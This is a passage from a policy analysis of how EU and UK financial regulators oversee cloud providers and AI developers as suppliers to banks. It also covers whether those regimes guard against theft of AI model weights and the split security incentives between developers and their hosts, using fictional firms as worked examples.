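The joint teams are a partial answer, since they can bring in specialists from several authorities. The ECB has inspected banks' IT security and outsourcing, and it now manages tests in which outside "ethical hackers" try to break into the largest banks' live systems. It has told more than 80 banking groups to prepare for such a test. This work gives supervisors relevant skills, although a bank's systems are much smaller than a hyperscaler's. UK regulators can also order a report from an outside expert.

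The speaker asked for oversight to focus on results rather than prescribe particular measures. This would reduce the risk that inspectors impose a bad technical solution, and it suits a regulator with less expertise than the provider. The regulator would still need engineers, however. If a provider promised to restore its login service within two hours, for example, someone at the regulator would have to judge whether the provider's test was realistic enough to support that promise.

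Expert inspectors would still need enough power to act on what they found. According to První zprávy, Beau has questioned whether the EU's current powers can make the largest technology companies change. Clancy and Pielichata reported similar doubts about control over American cloud providers.

### Whether duties overlap

A provider that runs the same service for banks in several countries may have to explain it separately to each regulator. Rey asks for "regulatory interoperability", meaning that DORA, the UK regime and American oversight should aim for comparable results even if their rules differ. Regulators would use one another's findings and avoid conflicting orders. The seminar speaker also wanted EU and national authorities to interpret DORA consistently.

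Sharing evidence would save work. If EU inspectors have already tested a provider's backup system, UK regulators gain little by asking for an identical test a month later. Sharing conclusions is riskier, because the second regulator might have noticed something the first missed. A good arrangement would let regulators reuse test results and documents while leaving each free to ask further questions.

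Financial firms also complain more broadly about overlapping rules. Carsten Schmitt, the chief financial officer of Commerzbank, writes that DORA is one of several EU laws on technology, alongside rules on AI, data protection, network security and digital products. Most have their own requirements for reporting incidents, with different definitions, thresholds, forms and deadlines. A bank may therefore have some staff filling in several reports about a failure while others are still trying to fix it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of legal changes, would simplify some of this reporting.

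Little of that burden comes from direct oversight, since DORA would require financial firms to report incidents even if no cloud provider had been designated. But more authorities are now involved. An official at the Eurofi seminar listed national supervisors, the ESAs, national cybersecurity authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and asked whether cyber supervision might eventually need a single EU structure, as supervision of large banks and money-laundering controls did. A central authority could ask each question once and employ more specialists in one place. It would have to work closely with national supervisors, who know how individual banks use the services and can order those banks to make changes.

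## AI developers as suppliers to banks

Neither the EU nor the UK has designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Existing law would allow both jurisdictions to do so if enough of the financial system came to depend on a developer's models. DORA covers digital services supplied on an ongoing basis, and the British test covers services of any kind. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could become a CTP if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability.

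### Three routes to the same model

A fictional developer, Quillon, sells a model that banks use to check outgoing payments for fraud. If a bank signs a contract with Quillon and sends each payment's details to Quillon's servers, Quillon is the bank's supplier, and in the EU it appears in the bank's register of ICT contracts. No financial regulator oversees Quillon itself. The bank's supervisor can only ask the bank how it chose the model and what it would do if the model stopped responding. Quillon may rent its servers from a hyperscaler that regulators do oversee, but overseeing the hyperscaler does not prevent faults in Quillon's own software.

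The bank could instead rent the model through a hyperscaler's platform, such as AWS's Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Its supplier is then the hyperscaler, and AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft come under both regimes. But both regimes concentrate on the services that matter most to the financial system, so a model that banks use to draft emails would get little attention. The bank may be able to keep checking payments while Quillon's servers are down if the hyperscaler runs its own copy of the model, but not if the platform only forwards requests to Quillon.

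The bank may also use the model without having chosen it. If Ledgerline, the account-keeping company, adds a fraud checker built on Quillon's model, the bank's contract is with Ledgerline, and the bank may not know whose model it is using. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that financial institutions must consider their dependence on model developers in this case too.

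| How the bank gets the model | Its supplier | Who regulators oversee directly today |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | Nobody, if the developer is OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Hyperscaler's platform | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, if the AI service is important enough |
| Another vendor's software | The vendor | The vendor, if it is a designated company; otherwise nobody |

Google is both a developer and a hyperscaler, so a bank that buys Google's own models from Google Cloud already deals with a designated company. A bank can also download a published model and run it on its own computers. The developer then provides no continuing service that the bank could lose or that regulators could base a designation on.

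A fault in Quillon's model could affect banks by all three routes at once. DORA's test can take account of all three, but the British test may cover only what Quillon sells directly to financial firms, even if most banks got the model from another company.

### How much British firms rely on outside AI

The best evidence on this is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the FCA run every two years. They published the latest one on 26 October, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire, reporting their own use of AI, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector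 grows but understanding lags*.

The table combines figures from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). "High-materiality" systems are those that firms consider most important.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
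| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all AI systems | – | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

The number of high-materiality systems rose, but their share fell from 16 to 7 per cent because firms added other systems much faster. The fall therefore does not show that firms depend less on AI. If the number of high-materiality systems had stayed level, the rise in the third-party share from 35 to 53 per cent would mean that outside suppliers provided about 50 per cent more of them. Because the number rose, the actual increase among respondents was larger, although the two samples are not identical.

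These percentages count systems, so a few heavy users strongly affect them. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43 per cent of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. "Third party" also covers every outside supplier, from OpenAI to a small fraud-detection company. The 53 per cent is good evidence that banks buy in much of their most important AI, but it doesn't measure how much they depend on the leading developers.

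In 2024, banks' choice of models was much less concentrated than their choice of cloud. The top three made up 73 per cent of reported cloud providers but only 44 per cent of model providers, according to the law firm CMS's *BoE/FCA*. In 2026, three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. A firm that rents a model through a platform may report the platform as its supplier, which would hide some of its dependence on the developer.

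Firms know far less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In the survey, 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77 per cent for internal ones, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank can test a model without knowing how it works, for example by running old payments through it and counting the frauds it catches. But the bank can't learn from that test whether the supplier's servers will stay up, or when the supplier plans to change the model. Wraight also reports that 54 per cent of respondents had difficulty applying their usual model-risk rules to vendors' models. Forty per cent rated critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern, and respondents expect that share to reach 63 per cent within three years.

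Breeden describes a shared responsibility model, published by a taskforce of authorities and firms, that divides the management of security risks between AI providers and their financial customers. Cloud providers and their customers divide work in a similar way. Under both arrangements, a bank can agree that a task belongs to its supplier without being able to check that the supplier has done it.

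### Whether a developer would meet the tests

Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). A supplier's customers count towards DORA's 10 per cent threshold only if they use it for critical or important functions. If 3,000 of the EU's 5,000 banks paid for Quillon's model, and 2,700 of them used it only to draft emails and summarise documents, Quillon's share would be 6 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, it would need another 200 banks to rely on it for something like fraud checks. Its customers would also need to hold at least a tenth of the sector's assets.

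Substitutability could be a bigger obstacle. Several companies sell capable models, and a bank that uses a platform may be able to switch between them without signing a new contract, but it would have to check that the replacement caught as many frauds and didn't block too many honest payments. DORA's threshold also counts firms that have no alternative provider with enough capacity. If Quillon failed and all its customers turned to its competitors at once, those competitors might not have enough computers to serve them.

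In the UK, the Treasury would have to judge whether the loss of a model could threaten financial stability or confidence. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that firms had not yet used advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, though the risk could grow rapidly. The autumn survey fits this assessment, as about 80 per cent of respondents had deployed AI agents, which can pursue a goal with limited human direction, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. While staff still make the decisions, losing a model is more likely to slow a bank's work than to stop it.

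This was a good reason not to designate a developer in April, but a weaker reason to wait until banks plainly cannot do without one. Designation usually takes about six months from the Treasury's first letter, and the company then has up to a year to map its systemic services. Regulators might therefore wait about 18 months to understand fully how the service worked, and banks' use of AI can change a lot in that time.

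### The dispute between Parliament and the Treasury

In September 2025, before the Treasury Committee reported, its chair asked AWS, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI how designation would affect them (Hillier, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*). According to Radmore, in *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*, the biggest providers expected designation and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller companies, and some that didn't focus on financial customers, did not expect to be designated. Meta said it had no specific strategy for financial services.

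The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It did not commit to designating any AI company. Hillier told reporters, "I simply cannot understand why this is taking so long" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

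The Committee had also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected this and said existing rules already applied. They were right about the banks, which must manage the risks of any technology they use. But those rules affect an undesignated developer only through its customers, most of whom admit they don't know its systems well.

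The Treasury has since carried out the recommendation for cloud providers, but only partly for AI providers. It designated Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sell AI models as well as computing, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Paris conference

EU officials have gone further in public. At the conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, where Beau questioned the strength of the EU's powers, they indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable and that no new designations were announced at the conference.

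The companies' interest could matter because DORA, unlike the UK regime, lets a supplier apply for designation. A developer might apply to reassure cautious banks, or to deal with one overseer instead of many national ones. Once designated, it would have to pay fees, admit inspectors and risk daily penalties for withholding information. Expressing interest to an official brings none of these obligations, so it is much weaker evidence of what developers will do than an application would be.

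### The case for supplier choice

If banks could easily change models, no single developer would be critical and regulators would have less reason to designate one. The technology trade association techUK made a version of this argument in a November 2026 paper on how competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial services grow, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). Wraight reports that techUK argues British finance doesn't need to own its technology to be "sovereign", as long as it has capability, control and choice.

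Being able to choose between AI developers would help a bank whose supplier raised prices or let quality decline. It would also make it easier for the bank to negotiate audit rights and notice of changes. It helps much less in a three-hour outage, unless the bank has already tested a second model and can switch to it at once. A bank that switches between two developers on the same platform also still depends on that platform, and two developers with separate contracts may rent servers in the same data centre. Direct oversight could reveal such a shared dependence, which a bank might never discover by comparing suppliers' offers.

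### What designation would protect

The main benefit of designating Quillon would be more reliable access to its model for banks. In the UK, the duties on disruption limits, testing and incident reporting would apply to its fraud-checking service. The change management rules could be especially useful for AI, because a new version of a model may behave differently even if it is better on average. For example, it might catch more fraud but also block a small employer's wage payments. Quillon would have to test such a change before making it.

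Some interruptions would be beyond a financial regulator's control. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). MeriTalk reports that the suspension also covered Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. A European bank that relied on either model could have lost access even though no server had failed. Designating Anthropic as a critical third party would not have allowed regulators in London or Brussels to overrule the order. They could have checked that banks had a fallback, but they can already do this by supervising the banks.

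The danger of someone stealing a model would also not lead to its developer's designation. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, leaves the original running, so banks would keep using it to check payments. Both regimes base designation on the harm that would follow if a supplier's service failed, so they do not count what a thief does with the copy, even if the thief uses it against banks. In April 2026 Andrew Bailey said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal. A developer with such a model would not qualify for designation under either regime if it had no financial customers. The developer of a much weaker model could qualify if enough banks needed that model to release payments.

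## Whether rules written for outages also guard against theft of AI models

Both regimes cover confidentiality and cyber-attacks as well as outages, but only where services to financial firms are at stake. If a thief copied an AI model from a designated cloud provider without disrupting any bank's service, the provider might not have to tell any financial regulator. Overseers could still press for repairs to systems that banks share with the AI developer, which would also make the model harder to steal.

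### How a theft differs from an outage

Security engineers distinguish availability, integrity and confidentiality. A bank's payment records are available if the bank can reach them when it needs them. They have integrity if nobody has altered them without permission, and they are confidential if only authorised people can read them. An outage is a loss of availability, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality and can leave availability and integrity intact.

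Customers notice an outage within minutes because their payments stop. Copying an AI model's files changes nothing they can see, so the host may discover a theft months later or never. The host can end an outage by restoring the service, but nobody can recall every copy of a stolen model. Changing passwords and fixing the security hole might keep the thief out in future, but the thief could still run the model without whatever limits on misuse the developer had placed around it.

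An outage first affects the host's customers and then the people who depend on them. When a model is stolen, the developer loses a trade secret, but the largest losses could fall on outsiders. For example, the thief could use the model to break into the network of a hospital that had never bought anything from the developer or the host.

A precaution against outages can increase the risk of theft, and vice versa. A bank can protect its payments system from a regional failure by keeping a second copy in another region, but doing the same with a model's weights gives a thief another place to steal them. A host that suspects someone is copying the weights may want to disconnect the machines at once, which would cause an outage for everyone using that model.

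### What the rules cover besides outages

Besides outages, the Lead Overseer's assessment under DORA covers data protection, physical security and cyber-attacks. Article 33 of DORA refers to the confidentiality of "data" without specifying whose, and the regulation's definition of a cyber-attack includes attempts to steal or expose an asset. The assessment has no separate item for staff access, but the Lead Overseer can recommend any security measure it considers relevant to services for financial firms, such as requiring two engineers to approve any access to a customer's storage.

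Read alone, the wording on data could cover an AI developer's weights. But the assessment concerns the risk that a provider may pose to financial firms, so an overseer who wanted to examine how well a host protects the weights would have to explain how their theft could affect a bank. The overseer could point to the real danger that a thief would use the model to attack banks. However, DORA limits inspections to systems that contribute to services for financial firms, and it describes security recommendations in terms of protecting those services. A system that holds only a developer's weights is therefore outside the inspection power, and probably outside the power to make recommendations too.

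The British rules also go beyond outages. The PRA's version of the duty to monitor internal risks would cover an engineer who might sell access to an intruder. The regulators' joint guidance, published by the Bank of England, adopts international definitions of "insider threat" and of "penetration testing", in which hired experts try to break into a system.

A breach of confidentiality can be a reportable incident in the UK even if it causes no disruption. But the rule covers only "assets belonging to firms", and "firms" means regulated financial firms, payment companies and market infrastructure such as clearing houses. An AI developer is normally none of these, so whether a theft is reportable could depend on who owns the weights. If a bank had trained its own version of a fraud model and stored it with the provider as part of a systemic service, the theft of that version could be reportable,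 even though the theft of the developer's original would not be.

### A theft that leaves every bank's service running

Suppose Norvane, a cloud provider, is under direct oversight in both the EU and the UK. Quillon, an AI developer, stores the weights of an unreleased model on Norvane's computers. An intruder working for a foreign government steals a Norvane engineer's login and uses an internal maintenance tool to open Quillon's storage. The intruder copies the weights out in small pieces over three weeks, while every bank's service runs normally. Norvane finds traces of the theft four months later.

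In the EU, Norvane would probably have no duty under DORA to report the theft to the authorities, because those reports come from financial firms and no bank has suffered an incident. The Lead Overseer assesses how promptly a provider tells its financial customers about material incidents, but Norvane could reasonably answer that this one didn't concern them. The overseers could demand Norvane's internal incident reports, with daily penalties for refusing, but they would have to know to ask. Regular requests for a list of serious intrusions into shared systems might solve that problem.

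The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, remains in force alongside DORA and has its own reporting duties for cloud providers, which may cover the theft of a model. The report would go to a cybersecurity authority, and the financial overseers might learn of the theft only if that authority told them.

In the UK, the theft would not count as a "CTP operational incident", because it disrupted no systemic service and the weights belong to Quillon. Fundamental Rule 6, the duty to be open with regulators, might still apply. If the maintenance tool can also open banks' storage, regulators would expect to hear that a foreign government had been using it. Norvane might reply that hosting Quillon's model is a separate business unconnected to finance. That would be persuasive if the tool worked only on Quillon's machines.

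Overseers' power to inspect depends on a similar link. EU overseers could inspect the engineers' login system and the maintenance tool if Norvane also used them to run banks' servers. They could also inspect the entrance controls of a building that housed both those servers and the AI chips, but not a separate cluster of AI chips with its own network and staff. UK regulators could demand information or order an expert report, but only in connection with their oversight of services for financial firms. Separating the AI cluster from the ordinary cloud makes it harder for an intruder in one to get into the other, but it also puts the cluster outside the financial overseers' powers.

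If the tool is shared, overseers could seek a repair on the banks' behalf. UK regulators could order one, while the Lead Overseer could only make a recommendation, which Norvane might decline. Quillon would also benefit from a repair, though it would not recover weights already stolen. Neither authority could easily justify requiring a safeguard that protected only Quillon's weights, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the AI cluster.

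Suppose the same tool could also open the storage where 40 banks keep their payment records. In the UK, Norvane might have to report the incident even if it couldn't prove that the intruder had read those records, because the definition covers assets whose confidentiality "is or may be" seriously harmed. The reports would go to the regulators and the affected banks. Quillon would have no right to them under the rules and would have to rely on its contract with Norvane to find out what had happened.

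In the EU, Norvane should tell the banks promptly, and each bank would then decide whether it had a major incident to report. A bank might well have one if the intruder had copied its records, but might not if the intruder had only had access to them. EU authorities could therefore receive few reports of an exposure that Norvane had to report directly in the UK.

Overseers in both places could inspect the tool and pursue a repair, but the repair might protect only the banks. Norvane could encrypt the payment records with keys that only the banks held, so that the tool no longer made them readable, and leave Quillon's storage unchanged. That could settle the overseers' concern about bank data without making it any harder to steal model weights again.

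### What it takes to stop a capable state

Much of operational resilience is about recovery. A host with tested backups can survive the loss of a server, but backups don't help once someone has copied a model's weights. The host has to prevent the copying or catch it before it finishes.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels. Each corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a system could probably stop.

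| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations and similar groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

A state can recruit one of the host's employees, tamper with equipment before delivery, or stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, on closely controlled systems that fewer people can reach, and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs.

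Another defence is to cap outgoing traffic, since the weights can be far larger than the text a model sends to its users. Suppose Quillon's weights take up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If Norvane capped the cluster's outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days. The cap only slows the theft, and the intruder in the example was patient enough to take three weeks, so someone must also watch for unusual traffic.

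The cap also makes recovery harder. If Quillon lost its second copy in another region, replacing it over the same connection would take those 18 days. Quillon would need a faster link for backups and have to guard it as closely as the weights.

Many ordinary precautions help against both outages and theft. For example, limiting each engineer's access and keeping good logs make a host harder to sabotage or steal from. But neither regime requires a cloud provider to show that it could stop a state from stealing an AI developer's weights. DORA's "ethical hacker" tests target a financial firm's own critical systems.

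*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes stricter security for the company's most capable model at the time, including early limits on outgoing data. The measures were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Under the company's safety policy, the standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This was a developer's own target in May 2025, so it is limited evidence of what developers can withstand now, and weaker evidence about their hosts. A developer's controls also depend on the host's. If Norvane's engineers can read Quillon's storage, Quillon cannot reach level 4 by improving security in its own offices and software.

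### How supervisors responded to AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In 2026 European financial supervisors concentrated on attacks that use AI models and said much less about theft of the models. Theft could make those attacks more common. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, dated 25 June 2026, considers it likely that malicious actors will eventually obtain models as capable as those that developers were then restricting to controlled defensive use. It lists leaks, theft, independent development and open access as possible routes, but does not estimate how likely each is.

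In its warning, the ESRB says AI models can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, where human experts once needed days or weeks. Software companies have often had about 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer published it. The ESRB expects the models to help defenders too, but thinks attackers will probably gain more in the short to medium term. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

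The ESRB asked authorities to account for the threat in their supervision and asked operators of financial infrastructure to review their defences. It also called for measures to give the EU access to new models, because the leading developers are elsewhere. None of this would directly protect a model's weights. Wider access is a reasonable response to AI-assisted attacks, but storing the weights in more data centres would give thieves more targets. European banks could instead use a model over a network without receiving its weights.

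The ECB wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks on 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan. In the short term, banks were to patch software faster, improve their monitoring and check that they were managing suppliers well enough. To free up staff, the ECB postponed an annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

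Some of the letter's advice would help protect model weights if hosts followed it. Buch advises banks to assume that intruders will get past their outer defences, to divide networks into segments and to give each user only the access they need. Those measures could have prevented one stolen login from giving access to Quillon's storage. But the letter is addressed to banks, not their suppliers. A bank can ask Norvane how quickly it patches the servers the bank rents, but it has no obvious right to ask how Norvane protects Quillon.

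The ECB's latest annual review found that 92 per cent of banks also had cyber and technology weaknesses of their own, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026).

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, told the G20 countries that cyber risk from frontier AI was the financial system's "most immediate concern". Martin (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, that Bailey wanted financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or in technology they share. An undetected theft of model weights would not cause such disruption when it happened, although an attack using the stolen model might do so later.

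By December the criticism had turned to the large technology companies. Clancy reported calls for European authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers to the AI cyber threat and to act on those companies' poor patching. Faster patching of a hyperscaler's shared systems would protect AI developers as well as banks, since an intruder could use the same flaw to stop a payments system or copy a model's weights.

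The ESRB warned, however, that if too many critical patches arrive at once, financial institutions may have to choose between staying exposed and testing less, which could cause outages. Cloud providers face a similar choice, and the UK rules require them to test every change to a systemic service before making it. Suppose attackers can exploit a newly published flaw in Norvane's login software within three hours, and Norvane needs five days to test the patch. Waiting would leave its customers exposed for nearly five days, but an untested patch could lock out all 40 banks. Norvane could reduce both risks by trying the patch on a few machines first and restricting outside access in the meantime.

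Overseers in both places could press Norvane to install patches faster. Without that pressure, Norvane may wait too long, because a faulty update that stopped payments would be obvious at once and reportable in the UK, while a theft of Quillon's weights during the five days of testing might never be discovered.

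## Whether AI developers and their hosts have split incentives

Many AI developers train and run their models on other companies' computers, so they rely on those companies to protect the model weights from theft. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company depends heavily on cloud providers that own the data centres and chips. A host would usually lose much less from a theft than the developer would, but the largest developers have enough bargaining power to buy many of the protections they want in their contracts. Those contracts do much less to protect outsiders, such as a hospital attacked with a stolen model.

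### The argument for overseeing hosts

The argument for overseeing the hosts of the most capable AI models has five premises:

1. Only the host can take some of the measures that protect a model from theft.
2. The host would bear little of the loss from a theft.
3. Contracts and pressure from customers do not correct this.
4. An overseer with direct powers over hosts could correct it.
5. The overseer would do so better than the alternatives, such as regulating only the developers or making hosts pay for the damage.

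If the first two premises are true, developers and hosts have split incentives: the party that can take a security measure doesn't bear most of the loss if it is missing. That alone doesn't justify regulation, because the parties may be able to bargain. A tenant who pays the heating bill can't insulate the roof, for example, but can offer the landlord a higher rent for doing so. The argument therefore needs the third premise, which rules out a similar bargain between a developer and its host. Whether the last two premises are true depends on what powers the overseer would have.

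### What only the host can do

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, shows how a host and an AI developer can divide responsibility for security. CoreWeave rents out computers for AI. The contract covers "bare metal" machines, on which the customer installs and runs its own software. OpenAI must secure that software, its data and its passwords. CoreWeave must protect its buildings and equipment, and watch for break-ins and suspicious activity.

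Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the developer's part in more detail. An employee who needed access to model weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also limited outgoing data and controlled which programs could run on employees' devices. It listed attacks on cloud providers among the threats and required partners to have "equivalent security controls", including protection against insiders.

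Anthropic has since updated its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this the most significant update yet. In a separate framework for complying with California's AI law and other rules, Anthropic now also describes how it protects model weights.

The table shows a typical division of the main protections.

| Protection | Who controls it | What the other company can do |
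|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks and cameras at the data centre | Host | The developer can ask for certain standards, and inspect them if the contract allows |
| Vetting of data-centre staff | Host | The developer can encrypt stored weights so that these staff cannot read them |
| Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware | Host and manufacturers | The developer can check some of it remotely |
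| Separation between customers | Host | The developer can rent whole machines, though it may still share a network |
| Developer's passwords, encryption keys and staff accounts | Developer | The host can offer secure tools for storing keys |
| Approval for developer's employees to read weights | Developer | The host can set similar rules for its own engineers |
| Limits on outgoing data | Both | Each can limit traffic on the systems it manages |

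Encryption lets a developer protect itself against some failures by the host. If Quillon, the fictional developer, keeps an encrypted backup at Norvane and holds the only key, a thief who takes Norvane's disks can't read it. A model in use is harder to protect, because the chips need the weights in readable form. Some hardware keeps the weights encrypted in memory, and the developer can withhold the key until it has checked which software the machine is running. But the machine is still in Norvane's building, where a skilled attacker might tamper with it.

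The host's staff are a particular concern. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's protection of its weights is at most as good as its host's security. This is too strong for an encrypted backup but roughly right for a model in use. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended the same protections to all its cloud environments.

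The two sides then disagreed about whether a host's staff counted as "insiders". Under its policy at the time, Anthropic did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Habryka estimated that including hosts' staff would raise the number of such people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Both may be right, since a technician can have access to a machine without permission to read its contents.

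On either reading, only the technician's employer can vet and supervise the technician. The first premise is true, but it covers only some of the protections a model needs. Even a perfectly secure host could not stop one of Quillon's own employees from leaking the weights.

### What a theft would cost the host

A host that kept to its contract may owe the developer nothing after a theft. CoreWeave promised OpenAI security at least as good as industry standards for similar cloud services. OpenAI is responsible for a breach of its data unless CoreWeave or a subcontractor fell short of the agreed standards. Ordinary security certificates don't require a host to withstand a state's best hackers, so OpenAI would probably bear the loss from a theft by such hackers unless the two companies had agreed on much stricter standards.

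The contract limits what CoreWeave would have to pay if it did fall short, but the amount is redacted in the published version. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI might argue that letting a thief copy its weights was a breach of confidentiality, and CoreWeave could reply that the contract sets a specific limit for security failures. The difference between these two interpretations could be worth billions of dollars.

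CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta settles that question in CoreWeave's favour. A breach of the security terms does not count as a breach of confidentiality and has its own liability limit, which is also blacked out. The agreement excludes compensation for lost profits, which could be much of what a developer loses when a competitor obtains its model.

Neither contract includes any promise to outsiders. CoreWeave agreed to cover third-party claims against OpenAI over a security breach CoreWeave caused, but the limit applies here too. A hospital would first have to win its case against OpenAI, which could be difficult when the thief's crime was the immediate cause of the damage.

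A host's reputation gives it a stronger incentive than these terms do. Banks and governments might move their data elsewhere if they learned that a thief had copied an AI model from the host's machines, though they can't react to a theft they never hear about. The same login systems may protect these customers and the AI developer, so the host already has reasons to secure those systems.

Suppose Norvane would lose $800 million in business if a theft of Quillon's model became public and was traced to Norvane, but this happens in only one theft in four. Norvane's average loss from a theft is then $200 million, while Quillon and the public could lose far more.

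Criminal law deters a host from stealing its customers' models but does little about careless security. In the discussion of his post, Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider such a theft worth the risk of attempting within a year. Max Hodak disagreed. He thought that being caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it, and that executives could go to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers took a similar risk when they cheated on emissions tests. Both were guessing, and only about deliberate theft. A manager who postpones a costly improvement to the locks or the login system faces no comparable threat of prison.

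The second premise is therefore largely true. A host can lose a good deal if a theft becomes public, but it would bear only a small part of the total loss.

### What a contract could secure

Suppose a measure at Norvane's data centre would reduce the yearly chance that someone steals Quillon's model by 2 percentage points. Norvane's average loss from a theft is $200 million, and it owes Quillon no compensation because it has kept to their contract. Quillon would lose $3 billion, and the public would lose $20 billion through attacks that use the model. The yearly value of the measure is 2 per cent of each loss:

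- for Norvane: 2 per cent of $200 million = $4 million;
- for Quillon: 2 per cent of $3 billion = $60 million;
- for the two companies together: $64 million;
- for the public: 2 per cent of $20 billion = $400 million;
- for everyone: $464 million.

If the measure costs $40 million a year and saves Norvane only $4 million in expected losses, Norvane won't pay for it alone. But the measure is worth $60 million a year to Quillon, which could pay Norvane $50 million a year to adopt it. Norvane would then be $14 million a year better off, and Quillon $10 million. Any annual payment between $36 million and $60 million makes both companies better off, so a contract can solve the problem of split incentives.

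If the measure costs $100 million a year, Norvane would need at least $96 million from Quillon, and Quillon would offer at most $60 million. They would not agree on a contract, although the measure is worth $464 million to everyone combined. In this case the obstacle is the harm to outsiders, who are not part of the negotiation.

Split incentives and harm to outsiders are therefore separate problems. If nothing stopped Norvane and Quillon from bargaining, they would be willing to spend at most $64 million. A case for regulation based only on split incentives would be weak wherever companies can bargain easily. Harm to outsiders can justify requiring the two companies to spend more, even when both are satisfied with their contract.

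The $100 million measure is worth its cost only if a theft would cost the two companies and the public at least $5 billion in total. The companies would lose $3.2 billion, so the public would have to lose at least $1.8 billion. Nobody can estimate the public's loss well, because it depends on what the model can do and who steals it. If the model mainly writes good advertisements, the risk of theft might justify little public intervention.

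Making the host pay compensation would also change its incentives. If Norvane had to pay Quillon $500 million after every theft, its average loss per theft would rise to $700 million, and the $40 million measure would be worth $14 million to it. If Norvane had to cover Quillon's full loss, the measure would be worth $64 million, so it would take the measure without a special payment. But Quillon might then become careless about its own passwords. The OpenAI contract deals with a related problem by dividing responsibility for third-party claims when both companies caused a breach.

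### How much bargaining power developers have

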